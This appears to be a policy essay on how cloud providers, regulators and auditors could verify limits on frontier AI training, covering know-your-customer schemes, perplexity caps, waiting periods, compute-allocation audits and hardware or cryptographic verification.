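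To verify a customer's work, the provider would first ask the customer to declare what it planned to train. A lab renting enough chips for a frontier run might say it planned to train several small models. The provider would compare this with its telemetry and its estimate of the operations used. If the records looked more like one large run, the provider would ask for an explanation or alert the regulator.

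Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for verifying limits on training. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 10 break a limit, and its classifier correctly labels 95% of both the jobs that comply and those that don't. It would catch nine or ten of the violations, but it would also flag about 50 compliant jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be wrong. A lab could also split a run between providers to avoid detection.

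*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a way for providers to check who is using large amounts of compute. The government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would verify the identity of any customer above the threshold, keep records, report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and refuse service if the government told them to. Egan and Heim argue that this is more precise than controlling chip exports, because a provider can end a customer's access at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after it has been exported.

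### What became of the US rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, adopted part of this approach. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for the cloud companies in January 2024 but hadn't issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it doesn't seem to have issued one since.

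The cloud provisions covered only foreign customers, so they would have done little about the deals between US labs. Amazon, for example, wouldn't have had to report Anthropic. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the provisions to domestic customers for this reason.

Existing measures apply mostly to developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which host a great deal of other labs' work, aren't on that list. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety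 Promises* reports that the federal government is considering giving it legal force, but on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

### The proposals of late 2026

The most detailed plan comes from Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It also delayed pretraining its next model by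 at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

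A third proposal, from outside the labs, is that companies spend a smaller share of their compute on making models more capable (Dean and Larsen, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and much of the freed compute goes to customers.

| Limit | Can a provider check it from chip use? | What else a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a large pretraining run | Partly, on its own machines | Records from every other site, and a way to tell the run from other research |
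| Waiting period for new models | No | Which model each job runs, and why |
| Risk assessment and outside testing | No | The model, and the staff who work on it |
| Cap on perplexity | No | The pretrained model, a common test, and the training code and data |
| Cap on research compute | Only the total number of chips | The lab's own records of each job |

Even the first row is harder to verify than it looks. During its six-week delay, Anthropic continued other research, so its chips presumably stayed busy. A provider can easily confirm that a cluster is idle, but it would have much more trouble confirming that a busy cluster isn't being used to pretrain the next flagship model, especially if the lab runs large experiments.

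The six-week delay is the limit that a provider can check best, but it may also achieve the least. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues meanwhile. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the comparison is a little unfair because the delay happens only once while the waiting period applies indefinitely. But a lab that delays a run while its algorithms keep improving can catch up quickly once it starts.

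### Why a power meter can't measure perplexity

Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens in a text it hasn't seen. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the token that really came first, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *n* tokens, then:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

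A provider's telemetry doesn't include these probabilities. To measure them, someone has to run the pretrained model on the test text, and OpenAI's test text is secret internal code. Kaplan points out that the two companies' scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic uses its own code. This problem looks solvable, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily prepare one dataset for everybody (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

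They worry more that labs could game perplexity measurements. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have to read the lab's training algorithms and datasets to catch subtler ones. A host normally sees neither, and a lab would be reckless to show them to a competitor.

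Kaplan's main criticism is that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If labs agreed to cap pretraining alone, Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning is also the stage of training that providers find hardest to tell apart from ordinary serving.

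Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides the only estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. It finds that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't take for granted, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. That would still be a large effect, and Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws.

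### Accounting for every chip

Verifying a cap on research compute requires better records than any provider has. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the lab logs each job's chip-hours, owner, and model, with pointers to the code and data. It converts chip-hours from different makes of chip into a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they make models more capable. It publishes the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

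The obvious way to cheat is to use chips that aren't in the log. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this would defeat almost any limit short of switching the chips off. For example, a lab could evade a waiting period by running the forbidden model on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

An auditor can use providers' ordinary billing records to check a lab's logs. Suppose the logs account for 1 million chips, but the lab's four providers have billed it for 1.1 million. The auditor then knows that 100,000 chips are missing from the logs and which companies to ask about them. The providers learn nothing new, because each handed over only its own invoices.

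Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to deceive them. That seems accurate enough to enforce a cap on research spending, but not a limit on single training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the 6% is a share of all a lab's chips, the error for a lab of that size would be about 71,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks.

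### When the inspector is a competitor

Heim and colleagues expect their measures to have only a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to the largest providers and customers. That is reassuring for a small startup, but less so for the race to build frontier models, because the companies in that race are the largest providers and customers.

A competing provider could abuse its role as verifier in opposite ways. If it is allowed to suspend a training run during an investigation, it has a lawful excuse to delay a rival, and a classifier that produces many false alarms will create more chances to do so. But SpaceX gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic, so it might instead ignore a violation to avoid losing that revenue.

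The provider would also learn from the inspection what the lab has declared it is training, whereas telemetry shows only that a cluster is busy. A regulator could avoid this by itself receiving the declarations and deciding whether to stop a run. The provider would then only have to send records and, if ordered, switch off the machines. Even so, it would learn from an unusual request for records that the regulator suspected its tenant.

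Providers' own labs are a bigger gap. Amazon can report on Anthropic, but no outside provider can report on what Google trains in its own data centres. A scheme that covered only rented chips would restrict labs that rent compute more than the providers they rent from. A lab that couldn't tell whether its provider was keeping to a limit would have a good reason to break it. Heim and colleagues would include chips that a company uses itself. Egan and Heim lean the same way but leave the question for further work.

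### Checking a limit without informing a rival

| Route | Readiness | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Providers report to a government | Billing records exist; no federal rule or dedicated agency does | Officials could leak the information or use it for political ends |
| Providers and labs report to a neutral body | Anthropic has started with embedded evaluators | The lab decides whom to admit and what to show them |
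| Hardware or mathematics proves a single fact | Research, apart from tests on small systems | It says nothing about chips that don't take part |

A government can compel every provider to report, even on the provider's own lab, which a voluntary scheme cannot do. It can also combine records from several cloud providers without the providers sharing them with each other. Egan and Heim ask for official guidance on what antitrust law allows competing providers to share, and reporting separately to one agency would avoid most of that problem. But an agency that held every lab's training schedule would be a target for spies and lobbyists. Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, also wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

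A neutral body could start sooner. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor how it allocates compute. Amodei says this work has begun. These evaluators can check a waiting period or a perplexity score, which no provider can. They will also know far more of Anthropic's secrets than Amazon does, so they too need firewalls and cooling-off periods. There is no sign yet of a body shared by the labs. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, so under those proposals each lab would check its own compliance.

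What such a body publishes also affects the race. Pachocki admitted that releasing OpenAI's perplexity figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). An auditor could instead announce only whether each lab was under the limit. Rivals would then learn who was keeping the agreement, which helps sustain restraint, but much less about who was ahead. Knowing who is ahead can encourage labs in a close race to cut corners.

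The third route is meant to avoid having to trust an auditor with secrets. For example, a lab could run its model on a common test inside a protected environment, which would release the score and a signed statement of what software produced it, while keeping the weights and the test secret. Confidential computing on a single server is probably already good enough for this. The score would be genuine for the model the lab submitted, but the lab might have a better one elsewhere.

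Checking a whole cluster is harder. One method is to record what the chips did and have a trusted machine repeat a random sample of the work. If a lab has falsified 1% of the records and the machine repeats the work in 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Another method is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

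Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two uses for these tools. One is to confirm that chips run only permitted, finished models, which would support a complete pause in training. The other is to confirm that training stays below an agreed number of operations, which is technically harder but would let some training continue. Neither is available yet. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty signed today would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites.

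Google would be signing the proof for work done on its own chips, so its competitors might reasonably reject it as evidence about Google. Rerunning a sample of the work on someone else's machines avoids that problem, provided those machines can run software written for Google's chips.
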